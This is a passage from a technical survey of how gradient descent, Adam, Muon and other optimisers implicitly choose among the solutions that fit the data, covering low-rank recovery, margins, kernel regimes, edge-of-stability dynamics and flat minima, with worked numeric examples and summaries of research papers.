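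They proved it only for measurements that commute, meaning that the matrices describing them give the same product in either order. The directions of stretching then stay fixed during training, and the problem reduces to a diagonal network. Chou and colleagues point out that at most d independent measurements of a d × d matrix can commute, but recovering even a rank-one matrix takes at least 2d − 1. The theorem therefore leaves out the cases in which recovery is possible.

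### Norm or rank?

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019), extended the theorem for commuting measurements to products of any number of matrices. The extension implied that depth should not matter, but in experiments it does, which made the conjecture less convincing. In an example from Chou and colleagues, the matrices to be recovered were 20 × 20 with rank two, and so had 76 degrees of freedom. Products of three or four matrices recovered them from little more than 76 random measurements, while products of two needed considerably more.

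*Implicit Regularization in Deep Tensor Factorization* (2021) recounts a rival conjecture by Arora and colleagues that no norm describes the outcome and one has to follow the path of training. They described a path where large singular values grow before small ones, an effect that is stronger in deeper products. Chou and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for the simple case where every entry is observed. In that case, larger eigenvalues reach their targets sooner, so stopping early gives a low-rank matrix.

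Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020), found a case where the lowest-rank solution does not have the lowest nuclear norm. In a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix, the entry in row 1, column 3 is 1, and the entries in row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 3 are both 100. Only these entries and their mirror images are known. A rank-two matrix fits them with a nuclear norm of 400. A rank-one matrix also fits them if the entry in row i, column j is the product of the ith and jth numbers in the list (1, 100, 1, 100). Some of its missing entries are 10,000, and its nuclear norm is 20,002. From an infinitesimally small initialization, gradient descent reaches the rank-one solution, which refutes the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues.

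Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen showed in 2020 that no other norm explains the choice either. Their example is a table with rows (?, 1) and (1, 0), where ? is the missing entry. Its determinant is the product of the main diagonal minus the product of the other two entries, so every exact fit has determinant −1. But if the layers start suitably matched in size and the steps are tiny, the determinant of their product changes at a rate proportional to itself, so it never crosses zero. About half of random starts have a positive determinant, and training from these can't reach an exact fit.

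From such a start, the missing entry times the bottom-right entry must stay larger than the product of the other two, which training brings close to 1. When the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01, the missing entry must be about 100 or more, and at 0.0001 it must be about 10,000 or more. As the loss approaches zero, the table gets closer to rank one, but the missing entry and every norm of the table grow without limit, even though setting the missing entry to 0 would allow an exact fit.

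Low rank therefore describes these cases better, though this has not yet been proved in general. For products of two matrices, Chou and colleagues report a proof that training from a small random start approximately recovers a low-rank matrix from suitable random measurements. The proof requires a number of measurements that grows with the square of the rank, and it is unclear whether that many are necessary. For products of three or more matrices, the question is open, even though these deeper products do better in experiments.

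### Margins in deeper networks

One result for classification also covers many non-linear networks. It requires the network to be homogeneous, which means that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^D for some fixed D. A ReLU network with D layers and no offsets has this property. Offsets after the first layer break it, and so do residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In both cases, the output becomes a sum of terms that scale by different powers of c.

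Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved in 2020 that gradient descent with small steps essentially keeps increasing the margin of such a network once the logistic or exponential loss is low enough. The margin is the lowest score on the training examples after dividing out the length of the weights. In a non-linear network, this differs from the distance between an example and the decision boundary. The direction of the weights approaches stationary points of the problem of finding the shortest weights that give every example a score of at least 1. At a stationary point, no small change improves the margin to first order.

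In a linear classifier, such a stationary point is the best solution, but in a network it need not be. Suppose a network with weights u1 and u2 gives the score u1² + 2·u2² to a single positive example at (1, 2). Among weights of length 1, the score is highest at (0, 1), where it is 2. But if u2 starts at exactly zero, its gradient is zero and training never changes it. Training then ends in the direction (1, 0), where the score is 1. This stationary point has half the best margin, and even the slightest change in u2 would improve it. Almost any random start avoids it here, but the theorem does not guarantee that larger networks will avoid similar points.

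The starting weights appear not to matter in this theorem, since the weights grow without limit. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) examines how this fits with the strong effect of large starting weights, and a calculation with the diagonal network suggests an explanation. With the same example and all the u's and v's starting at 10, the direction of (w1, w2) stays close to the Euclidean answer until the score is in the hundreds. The loss is then below e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Training in practice stops long before that, so the starting weights still decide the result.

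### When a network behaves like a fixed kernel

A large start leads to the Euclidean answer in the diagonal network because the weights barely move in relation to their size. The same can happen in non-linear networks. Close to its starting weights w₀, any network whose output changes smoothly with its weights satisfies

output at x ≈ starting output at x + (w − w₀)·φ(x),

where φ(x) is the list of slopes of the output with respect to the weights at the start. This is a linear model with φ(x) in place of x. If the approximation holds throughout training with squared error, gradient descent ends at the fitting solution nearest to the start, as in any linear model.

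The product φ(x)·φ(x′) is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. In the diagonal network with all weights at α, this kernel is 8α² times x·x′, which is the kernel of the plain linear model. Training from large weights therefore gives the same solution as training the plain model.

Making a network very wide can have the same effect as starting it with large weights. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of k neurons and divides by √k. The slope of the output with respect to each weight is then about 1/√k, so k weights can together change the output by 1 if each moves by about 1/√k. With a million neurons, each weight moves by only about 0.001. The slopes hardly change, so the kernel is practically the same at the end of training as at the start.

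Researchers call this the kernel or lazy regime. In the feature learning regime, by contrast, the slopes change and the network adapts its internal features to the data. Which regime a network is in depends on both its width and its starting weights. For two-layer matrix products of width k with random starting weights, Woodworth and colleagues find that the transition depends on the starting output multiplied by √k. A wide network can therefore be in the kernel regime even if its output starts near zero, but it stays out of that regime if the starting weights shrink fast enough as the width grows.

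The kernel regime made it possible to prove that very wide networks reach zero training loss, and it describes exactly which function they learn. But the architecture and the starting weights fix the kernel before training begins, so the regime cannot reproduce the preference for sparse solutions. In experiments with deep ReLU networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that standard starting weights lie right at the edge of the kernel regime. They argue that the success of deep learning depends more on what happens outside that regime.

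The kernel account leaves out how neurons change direction when a two-layer ReLU network starts from small weights. Chou and colleagues describe an early phase in which the output is still near zero and the neurons barely affect one another. During this phase, each neuron turns towards one of a few directions determined by the data. In their two-dimensional illustration, every neuron points in one of three directions after 3,000 steps. The wide network therefore computes, for a while, the same kind of function as a network with very few neurons. When the outputs become large, the neurons begin to interact, and the theory generally cannot predict where they end up.

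### Regression with ReLU neurons

Even one ReLU neuron is difficult to analyse. A training example with w·x below zero has no effect on the neuron's weights. The set of examples that do have an effect can change during training, and the final weights depend on the order in which examples drop out. Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir proved in 2021, using only three training examples, that no single penalty on the weights describes the final weights for every data set. When training does fit the data, the final weights are at most twice as far from the starting weights as the nearest solution that fits.

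At the other extreme, if all the training inputs are at right angles to one another, fitting one example does not affect the fit to the others. Earlier work showed that in this case gradient descent with tiny steps reaches exactly the minimum-norm solution.

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied the intermediate case of inputs that are nearly at right angles, as random inputs are when each consists of very many numbers. For networks with one or two ReLU neurons, they proved that the set of active examples soon stops changing and that training ends near the minimum-norm solution without reaching it. If the n training inputs each consist of d independent numbers with variance 1, the remaining distance is of the order of √(n/d). With 100 examples and a million numbers per input, this is 0.01 times a constant.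 The result holds for finite step sizes and for any desired outputs that are neither too close to zero nor too large.

The theorem requires the dimension d to exceed a large multiple of n². For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, d would have to be more than 2.5 billion numbers per image, but they have only about 3,000. Real images are also far from independent random numbers. The theorem is best read as showing that the linear result still holds with a mild non-linearity when examples hardly interact, whereas most useful learning depends on interactions between examples.

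The starting weights can also determine which solution training reaches among those that compute the same function. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, trained two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs. The neurons in such a network can be continuously rotated into one another without changing its output, so its perfect solutions form a connected surface. With small steps, training ended at the point on this surface closest to the random starting weights. All these solutions generalise perfectly, so the choice among them doesn't affect predictions.

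### Deeper and practical networks

A modern language model differs from all of these networks in several ways. It has dozens of layers with residual connections, so it is not homogeneous. Its attention layers, which set how much each word draws on the others, contain products of weights inside an exponential. Engineers train it with Adam rather than plain gradient descent, and its starting weights are neither infinitesimal nor large enough to fix the kernel. No theorem described here covers this combination, and several assume without proof that training reaches zero loss.

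Even much simpler cases are unresolved. Chou and colleagues call the extension of the early-phase results to ReLU networks with more than two layers "widely open". They also doubt that training a deep non-linear network always amounts to minimising some simple quantity. If it does not, the architecture and the starting weights would not be enough to predict the solution, and one would have to follow the training itself.

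## Do different optimisers reach different solutions?

The theorems so far mostly concern plain gradient descent, which developers of large language models rarely use. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 models with the highest scores on one public index. Every optimiser their developers have disclosed is a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. (AdamW is a version of Adam that handles weight decay separately from the gradient.) These optimisers use the same gradient as gradient descent but compute different steps from it, so they can reach different solutions that fit the data.

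### What Adam and Muon do to a gradient

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its slope and one of its squared slope. Each step moves the weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second. A weight whose slope stays at 100 therefore moves as fast as one whose slope stays at 0.01, while a weight whose slope keeps changing sign hardly moves. If the averages cover only the latest slope, the ratio is always +1 or −1. This idealised Adam, called sign descent, moves every weight downhill by the same amount.

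Muon works on whole matrices of weights. It averages the recent gradients of a layer into one matrix, then sets all the nonzero singular values of that matrix to 1 and keeps their directions. For example, the gradient with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values of 3 and 1. Muon turns it into the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contains both directions equally. Sign descent turns it into a matrix of ones, which contains only the stronger direction. In practice Muon uses a fast approximation of the singular-value step, and engineers usually use Adam for weights that don't form a matrix.

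In the running example, the slope for w2 is always twice the slope for w1. Sign descent uses only the signs of the slopes, so from (0, 0) it raises both weights equally until they fit the example at (5/3, 5/3). (The steps have to shrink near the end, or the weights keep jumping across the line of solutions.) No other solution has a smaller largest weight. If neither weight exceeds m, then w1 + 2·w2 can't exceed 3m, so m has to be at least 5/3 for the output to reach 5.

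Full Adam also ends at (5/3, 5/3) if it converges, because the factor of two appears in both of its averages for w2 and cancels. This solution predicts 5/3 on the new input (1, 0), whereas gradient descent's solution predicts 1. Muon ends at (1, 2), like gradient descent, because a matrix with one row has only one singular value, so there is nothing to equalise. With several training examples, the signs of the slopes can change partway through training, and this argument no longer applies.

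### Which margin each optimiser maximises

With the logistic loss, the weights of a linear classifier grow without limit, and the optimiser determines their direction. For a single positive example at (1, 2), sign descent tends to the direction (1, 1), which gives the highest possible score if no weight may exceed 1. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) extended such results to networks with hidden layers. They proved that the limiting direction is again a stationary point of the margin problem, with a measure of the weights' size that depends on the optimiser.

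| Optimiser | Measure of the size of the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | Square root of the sum of the squared weights |
| Adam, or sign descent with momentum | Largest absolute weight |
| Muon on every weight matrix | Largest singular value of any weight matrix |
| Muon on matrices, Adam on the rest | The larger of the Muon and Adam measures, after rescaling the Muon measure by the ratio of their learning rates |

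The theorem covers classification into two classes by a homogeneous network whose output changes smoothly with its weights. The smoothness condition excludes ordinary ReLU networks but allows neurons that output max(0, z)². Training must be continuous in time. For a network of degree D, the learning rate must fall faster than t^(1/D − 1), but slowly enough that its total over time is infinite. Gronich and Vardi also assume that the direction of the weights converges and that its margin is positive. As with gradient descent, a stationary point need not have the best margin.

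Gronich and Vardi analyse Adam without the tiny constant that engineers add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Gradients shrink towards zero late in training, so if the constant is included, it eventually dominates the denominator and Adam behaves like gradient descent. This is why Adam maximises the Euclidean margin in a 2021 proof that includes the constant. Gronich and Vardi argue that leaving it out is more realistic because in practice it is usually negligible throughout training.

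They tested the result by training two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits in 2,048 MNIST images, until the loss fell to 10⁻⁸. Across ten random starts, each type of optimiser reached the largest margin by its own measure. Ordinary ReLU networks showed the same pattern, even though they appeared to violate the condition needed to extend the proof to them.

### When the easy feature is misleading

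We cannot tell from the margin which features of the data a network uses. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Rich and the Simple*, using data in which one class forms two clusters, centred at about (0.23, 0.3) and (0.23, −0.3), and the other forms one cluster at about (−0.38, 0). A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but a boundary that bends around the single cluster does slightly better. Two-layer ReLU networks learned the straight line when trained with gradient descent and a bent boundary when trained with Adam.

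The difference comes from the sizes of the slopes. All three clusters push a neuron's first weight in the same direction, but the upper and lower clusters partly cancel each other's effect on the second weight, so its slope is smaller. Gradient descent therefore turns the neurons towards the first coordinate, while sign descent moves both weights at the same speed regardless of slope size. Vasudeva and colleagues proved this for sign descent with unlimited data, a linear loss and fixed outgoing weights. In an experiment with 5,000 examples and the logistic loss, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent's at a similar training loss.

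The experiments compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches. The gaps between the two were much larger when the data included a misleading feature that predicts the label in training but not in the test.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch: accuracy after swapping the colours | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit above a vehicle: accuracy on the worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
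| Same, after refitting the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Boolean features: test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

In the first task, every training image of a 0 had a red patch in the corner, and every 1 or 2 had a green one. In the second, the network had to tell cars from trucks in the lower half of an image, while a handwritten digit in the upper half agreed with the label 95% of the time. Guessing would score 50% on the worst group, so the scores there show that both networks relied mostly on the digit, though the one trained with Adam did so less. The refitted scores show that both had also learned a good deal about the vehicles but made little use of it. In the Boolean task, a rule on eight bits always gave the label, and a single bit had a correlation of 0.9 with the label. This is the cleanest comparison of the three, because Vasudeva and colleagues evaluated both networks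 at the same training loss.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found a case where SGD does better. They lit one extra pixel in each MNIST training image, at a position that depended on the digit, so a small convolutional network could classify the image by either the digit or the pixel. They chose the best learning rate for each optimiser and tested the networks on digits without the pixel and on digits with the wrong one. With a pixel of normal brightness, the SGD network relied on the digit alone for longer and reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel than the Muon or Adam networks. When digit and pixel disagreed, the final SGD network followed the digit more often and the final Muon network followed the pixel more often. As they made the pixel brighter, the advantage moved from SGD to Muon.

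This crossover explains why the two sets of experiments seem to disagree. A two-layer linear network shows the mechanism when it starts near zero and has to learn two directions with singular values of 4 and 1. Gradient descent learns the stronger direction first, as in matrix completion. An idealised Muon grows both as t² until each reaches its target, so the weaker direction is complete at time 1, when the stronger is a quarter of the way to its target. The stronger direction finishes at time 2.

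SGD therefore favours whichever feature is stronger in the data. Losing this preference helped in Vasudeva and colleagues' experiments, where the misleading feature was stronger, but hurt in the experiment with a faint pixel, where the digit was both reliable and stronger. "Simple" is ambiguous here, since a lit pixel is a simpler rule than the shape of a digit, but SGD still learned the digit first because its signal was stronger. Both groups accept that the better optimiser depends on the data, and Vasudeva and colleagues say explicitly that they don't recommend Adam for every purpose.

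### Shared structure and memorised cases

Dragutinović and colleagues also looked for cases without a misleading feature. In one task, a linear network had seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven outputs, all connected through a shared hidden layer. The network had to produce the same vector for a number whatever its source. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. Training with SGD produced a shared representation that worked on the other 35. Muon without momentum reached an equally low training loss but failed on most of the unseen combinations.

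They attribute this to a race between routes through the network. Gradient descent learns a shared representation faster than a separate solution for each training pair, because every pair contributes to the shared representation's gradients. Equalising the singular values removes this speed advantage.

In a second task, a two-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in jumps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it also handled the unseen jump of −2 almost as well as the jump of 2, but it did not when trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW. SGD lost this advantage when the experimenters used the cross-entropy loss that language models use, and also when they added layer normalisation or the fully connected layers that ordinary transformers contain. So a network trained with SGD can learn a shared rule that the same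 network trained with Muon does not, but this example gives little reason to expect that difference in a full-size language model.

### Equal error, different functions

In most of these experiments, one optimiser gave better predictions than another. *Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues, 2026) examined a case close to the saturation regime, in which test error barely distinguishes the solutions. They predicted how much S&P 500 stock prices would move the next day from their movements over the previous 100 days. They combined each of four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned the learning rate and weight decay of each combination, and trained each one 13 times.

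The twelve average errors on 564,795 held-out observations ranged from 0.575 to 0.591, on a scale relative to the variation in the data. In 59 of the 66 possible comparisons, the researchers could detect no difference in error. (None of the networks beat a simple linear formula based on weekly, monthly and quarterly averages, which scored 0.567.)

To test whether the functions also differed, they trained networks from the same starting weights on the same batches in the same order, changing only the optimiser configuration. In 11 of 12 comparisons between optimisers, the predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those from repeated runs of either optimiser alone. The gaps between predictions were 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. For example, fully connected networks trained with SGD and Adam had errors that differed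 by 0.00002 but predictions that were 0.059 apart on the same scale.

A recurrent network trained with Adam also put more weight on recent days, while one trained with Muon put more on the middle of the 100-day window. Cortesi and colleagues then used the forecasts to sort stocks into portfolios, over a period that included the training data. Two fully connected networks gave almost the same return for their risk before trading costs, with Sharpe ratios of 0.420 and 0.411, but one required replacing 16.3% of the portfolio each day and the other 10.5%.

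The comparison does not fully isolate the update rule, because each combination had its own tuned weight decay, which may explain some of the divergence. Stock movements are also very noisy, so more functions than usual can reach the same error. But the result is direct evidence that functions with similar test errors can differ, and that rerunning the same training would not reveal their full range.

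### Choosing an optimiser for its solutions

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should choose and design optimisers for the kind of solution they reach, even if training is slower. Researchers usually compare optimisers on other measures, such as final validation loss, which *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses to rank 11 tuned optimisers. Pascanu and colleagues trace this habit to convex problems with a single lowest point, where the optimiser affects only how fast training gets there. They point out that a neural network's architecture determines which functions it can represent, while the optimiser helps determine which of those functions training can reach.

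In one example, they tested forgetting by training a small network on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. They compared SGD and AdamW with Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how changing one weight affects the slope for another. They started all three from the same weights and tuned each one's settings separately. The network trained with Shampoo remembered the earlier tasks best, and its hidden activations occupied fewer dimensions. They suggest this is because compact representations leave more room for later tasks.

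Pascanu and colleagues' other example is sparsity. If each weight's slope is multiplied by a power of that weight's size, small weights hardly move and training favours solutions with few large weights. Multiplying by the size itself gives multiplicative steps like those in the mirror-descent example, and a diagonal network achieves a similar effect through its architecture. To someone who objects that there is then no need to change the optimiser, they reply that one route may be easier than the other, and that someone fine-tuning an existing model can change its optimiser but not its architecture. They also consider the objection that learning should leave such preferences to the data, and answer that every optimiser has a bias anyway, so it is better to understand it and use it deliberately.

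### How much survives careful tuning?

Poor tuning can create false differences between optimisers. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) measured the expected shortfall in performance from trying only some of 23 settings. With one setting chosen at random, the shortfall was 7.5% for AdamW and 13.7% for Muon; with ten, it was 0.1% and 0.7%. These figures concern performance, not the functions that the networks learned, but one untuned run per optimiser is weak evidence of a difference in either.

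Different optimisers often still reach different functions after tuning, as the stock forecasts show, but studies disagree about which optimiser does best. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) tuned each optimiser on ordinary validation data and then tested the networks on a different kind of data. Optimisers that use the same step size for every weight, such as SGD, mostly did better than adaptive ones such as Adam. Vasudeva and colleagues found the opposite on their data.

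In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned SGD, Adam and Muon separately for image classifiers, and Adam and Muon for small language models. Muon had the best average performance on corrupted images and text, and its features worked at least as well as the others' on all the new image tasks. But the networks had equal training budgets, not equal losses, so some of Muon's advantage may come from reaching a lower loss. The paper proves that Muon has a larger margin than Adam at the same loss, but only for a one-layer model.

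Similar optimisers don't always have similar effects. Shampoo without its accumulation of past gradients takes the same kind of step as Muon without momentum. Yet Pascanu and colleagues found that activations occupied fewer dimensions in networks trained with Shampoo than in those trained with AdamW, while Ruan and colleagues found that they usually occupied more dimensions with Muon than with Adam. In an image transformer, the average effective number of dimensions was 6.9 with Muon and 1.9 with Adam. Pascanu and colleagues associate fewer dimensions with less forgetting, whereas Ruan and colleagues associate more dimensions with better transfer. Engineers cannot yet choose an optimiser for a desired property from its update rule alone.

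For language models, the relevant comparison is between Adam and Muon, and the evidence is mixed. In the 12 paired comparisons of stock forecasts, changing the optimiser changed the predictions more than rerunning the same optimiser did, except between Adam and Muon in a transformer. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that many common optimisers show the same relative generalisation in language models, although models that generalise equally well can still compute different functions.

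Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on new data, does reveal a difference. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that fine-tuning an Adam-trained model with Muon degrades its performance and disrupts what it has already learned. The effect is smaller with LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to small additions to the weights. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that models forget less when fine-tuned with the optimiser used in their original training. It also found consistent differences between optimisers in the singular values of the trained weights and in the models' activations. Adam and Muon therefore leave language models in different states, even where the models' predictions before fine-tuning are hard to tell apart.

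## Does training prefer flat regions of the loss, and do these generalise better?

Many of the theorems so far assume very small steps and exact gradients. Practical training uses larger steps and noisy gradients, and both can steer it towards flat minima, around which the loss rises slowly. The evidence that flat minima generalise better is weaker. Among networks trained on the same data, those at flatter minima often generalise better, but there are clear counterexamples, and the usual measures of flatness can change even when the network computes the same function.

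Those measures come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. Researchers call the largest eigenvalue the sharpness and the sum of the eigenvalues the trace.

### Large steps cannot settle in sharp minima

Suppose the loss depends on one weight and has curvature S at its minimum. At a distance x from the minimum, the slope is about S·x, so a gradient descent step with step size η changes the distance from x to (1 − ηS)·x. The distance shrinks if S is below 2/η, but if S is larger than that, each step overshoots and lands further away on the other side. A step size of 0.1 therefore rules out minima with a curvature above 20.

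In the running example, the curvature along (1, 2) is 10 at every fitting solution, so gradient descent converged for any step size below 0.2. The step size could not affect which solution it reached. But in a network with a hidden layer, some fitting solutions are sharper than others. For example, the network a·max(0, b·x) with one training example, x = 1 and y = 6, has loss (ab − 6)² when b is positive. The sharpness at a fitting solution is then 2(a² + b²), which is 26 at (a, b) = (2, 3) and about 1,800 at (0.2, 30). With a step size of 0.01, the limit on sharpness is 200, so gradient descent can settle at (2, 3) but not at (0.2, 30).

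Training can move from a solution just above the sharpness limit to one below it. With a step size of 0.06, the limit is 33.3, and the fitting solution (1.5, 4) has a sharpness of 36.5. If training starts beside it at (1.5, 4.1), the error ab − 6 changes sign at every step and grows in size from 0.15 to about 2.1 by step 13. But each step also multiplies b² − a² by 1 − 4η²(ab − 6)², so large errors make the two weights more equal. This lowers the sharpness until the oscillation dies out. Training ends near (1.73, 3.47), where the sharpness is about 30.

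### The edge of stability

Full-size networks behave similarly for most of training, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. When they trained networks with gradient descent on the whole training set at once, the sharpness rose to 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value while the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over long ones. In one network with a step size of 0.01, the sharpness climbed to 200, the weights began to oscillate, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later before falling again.

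So gradient descent moves towards sharper regions here, not flatter ones, until the step size limits the sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again. Steps small enough to avoid the limit are impractical. With almost infinitesimal steps, the sharpness of one convolutional network rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so avoiding the limit would require a step size below 0.0009.

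Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why the oscillation lowers the sharpness in general. Let the weights oscillate around a point w̄ along the sharpest direction u, so that they are currently at w̄ + x·u. The gradient there is approximately

gradient at w̄ + x·S·u + ½x²·(gradient of the sharpness at w̄).

The middle term changes sign with x and averages out. The last term contains x², so it always has the same sign, and every step of gradient descent is also a small step towards lower sharpness. Averaged over the oscillation, training follows the steepest path down the loss that keeps the sharpness at or below 2/η. The equation Cohen and colleagues derive for this path accurately predicts the long-run course of training on a range of networks, but they do not explain why the sharpness rises in the first place.

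The limit on sharpness depends on the optimiser. Momentum with the common setting of 0.9 raises it from 2/η to 3.8/η. For Adam, the limit applies to the curvature after rescaling each weight by Adam's own denominator, so a minimum that is too sharp for gradient descent may be stable under Adam. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) derives equations for the averaged path under momentum and Adam, and these also track real training runs. When training uses random batches, larger steps and smaller batches keep the sharpness lower, though it does not settle at a fixed value.

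### Which functions the limit rules out

In the two-weight network, the step size affects only the weights. Both (2, 3) and (0.2, 30) compute 6·max(0, x), so ruling out one of them doesn't change any prediction. The limit rules out a function only if it excludes every setting of the weights that computes it.

Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, worked out which functions this excludes for networks with one hidden layer and a single input number. Such a network computes a line with bends in it. They judged each function by its flattest weights and proved that, if no bend falls exactly on a training input, gradient descent can settle at the function only if

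sum over all bends of (change in slope × g at the bend) ≤ 1/η − 1/2,

where changes in slope count as positive and the loss is half the mean squared error. The factor g depends on the training inputs. It is large in the middle of them, small near the edges and zero outside. For inputs at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, g is about 0.35 at 0 and 0.056 at 1. A function that bends only at 0 can therefore change slope there by up to 27 if the step size is 0.1, but only by 4.2 if it is 0.5. At 1, the limit is about six times looser. The same condition applies to training on random batches. In an experiment, Mulayoff and colleagues tripled the step size when training was already close to a minimum. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different, smoother function that also fitted the data.

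Whether this kind of smoothness prevents memorisation depends on where the inputs lie. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer ReLU networks with multidimensional inputs. If the inputs fill m-dimensional balls inside a larger space, the gap between training and test error for all networks below the 2/η limit shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m + 4)), where n is the number of examples. The exponent depends on m, not on how many numbers each input contains. The rate is still slow, since even for inputs on lines (m = 1), halving the bound takes 64 times as much data.

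There is no such guarantee if the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere. A flat cut can separate any point on a sphere from all the others, so each example can have a neuron that responds to it alone. The loss is an average over n examples, so each of these neurons adds very little curvature. Liang and colleagues proved that, for any labels between −1 and 1, some network with at most n neurons fits them with a sharpness of at most 1 + 3/n. With 1,000 examples, any step size up to about 1.99 allows such a network, even if the labels are random.

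Gradient descent also finds such solutions in practice. In an experiment with inputs of 50 numbers each and noisy labels, a network trained on points from a sphere had an error of 1.02 relative to the noise-free labels. This was about equal to the variance of the noise, so the network had memorised the noise. A second network, trained on points from 20 lines, had an error of 0.07. Most neurons in the first network responded to fewer than 10% of the examples, while many in the second responded to between 10% and 40%.

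### How noise produces a slow drift

Noise can favour flat solutions even when the steps are too small for the 2/η limit to matter, as long as the noise persists after the network fits the data. Noise from random batches disappears once the loss on every example is zero, because every batch then has a zero gradient. Theorists therefore study label noise, which adds a new random number to the desired output at each step.

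In the two-weight network, the desired output becomes 6 + ξ, where ξ is the noise, and each step multiplies b² − a² by 1 − 4η²(ab − 6 − ξ)². The squared term is positive whatever the sign of the noise, so b² − a² keeps shrinking. With a step size of 0.01, noise of variance 1 and a start at (2, 3), b² − a² shrinks by about 0.05% per step and halves in roughly 1,500 steps. The weights drift along the curve ab = 6 towards (2.45, 2.45), the flattest solution.

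In larger networks, noise pushes the weights off the set of fitting solutions and the loss pulls them back, so they jitter around the set. Nothing pulls them back when they move along it. As at the edge of stability, effects proportional to the jitter average out, while those proportional to its square accumulate. Label noise is strongest in the directions of highest curvature, so the weights drift towards solutions where the Hessian has a smaller trace. Each step moves them by an amount proportional to η², where η is the step size, so the drift takes about 1/η² steps to matter, or 10,000 steps at a step size of 0.01 and a million at 0.001.

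Guy Blanc and colleagues described this mechanism in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019), but their analysis covered too few steps for the weights to move far. Alex Damian and colleagues combined many such local analyses in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021). They also started networks at solutions with 100% training accuracy but poor test accuracy, where ordinary SGD would stay. With 20% of the labels flipped at random during training, SGD moved to flatter solutions, and test accuracy matched that of normal training or came within 1% of it.

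Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, described the whole path of the drift in the limit of small steps. They applied their result to the diagonal linear network and showed that, when the true rule is sparse, SGD with label noise needs only about as many examples as the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, however large the starting weights.

This drift can also change predictions. For the diagonal network in the running example, the smallest possible trace at a fitting solution is 8·(|w1| + 4·|w2|). This is 40 at (5, 0) and 80 at (0, 2.5), so label noise moves the network to (5, 0), where it predicts 5 on the new input (1, 0). Without noise, the same network predicts about 0 if its initial weights are tiny and about 1 if they are large. The factor of 4 is the square of the second input number. With many random examples these factors are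 nearly equal, so the drift favours sparse solutions.

*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), however, argues from a solvable model that SGD favours solutions where the gradient fluctuates least from step to step. These are also the flat solutions when all outputs are equally noisy, but they need not be otherwise. *Learning the identity* (2026) trained two-layer linear networks with two outputs, one of which had much less label noise than the other. When the smaller noise variance was 0.0001, theory predicted that the first layer would shrink one direction to about a tenth of its size and the second would stretch it back, and the trained networks came close to this. Two layers that did not rescale this direction would compute the same function with much less curvature in the loss.

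### The rescaling objection

There are two main reasons to expect flat minima to generalise. First, their weights can be stored less precisely. A weight that can move by 0.01 without raising the loss takes about 6.6 fewer bits to store than one that can move by only 0.0001, and networks with short descriptions have better guarantees on their true error. Second, small changes to the weights shift a classifier's decision boundary, so at a flat minimum the boundary probably lies some way from the training examples.

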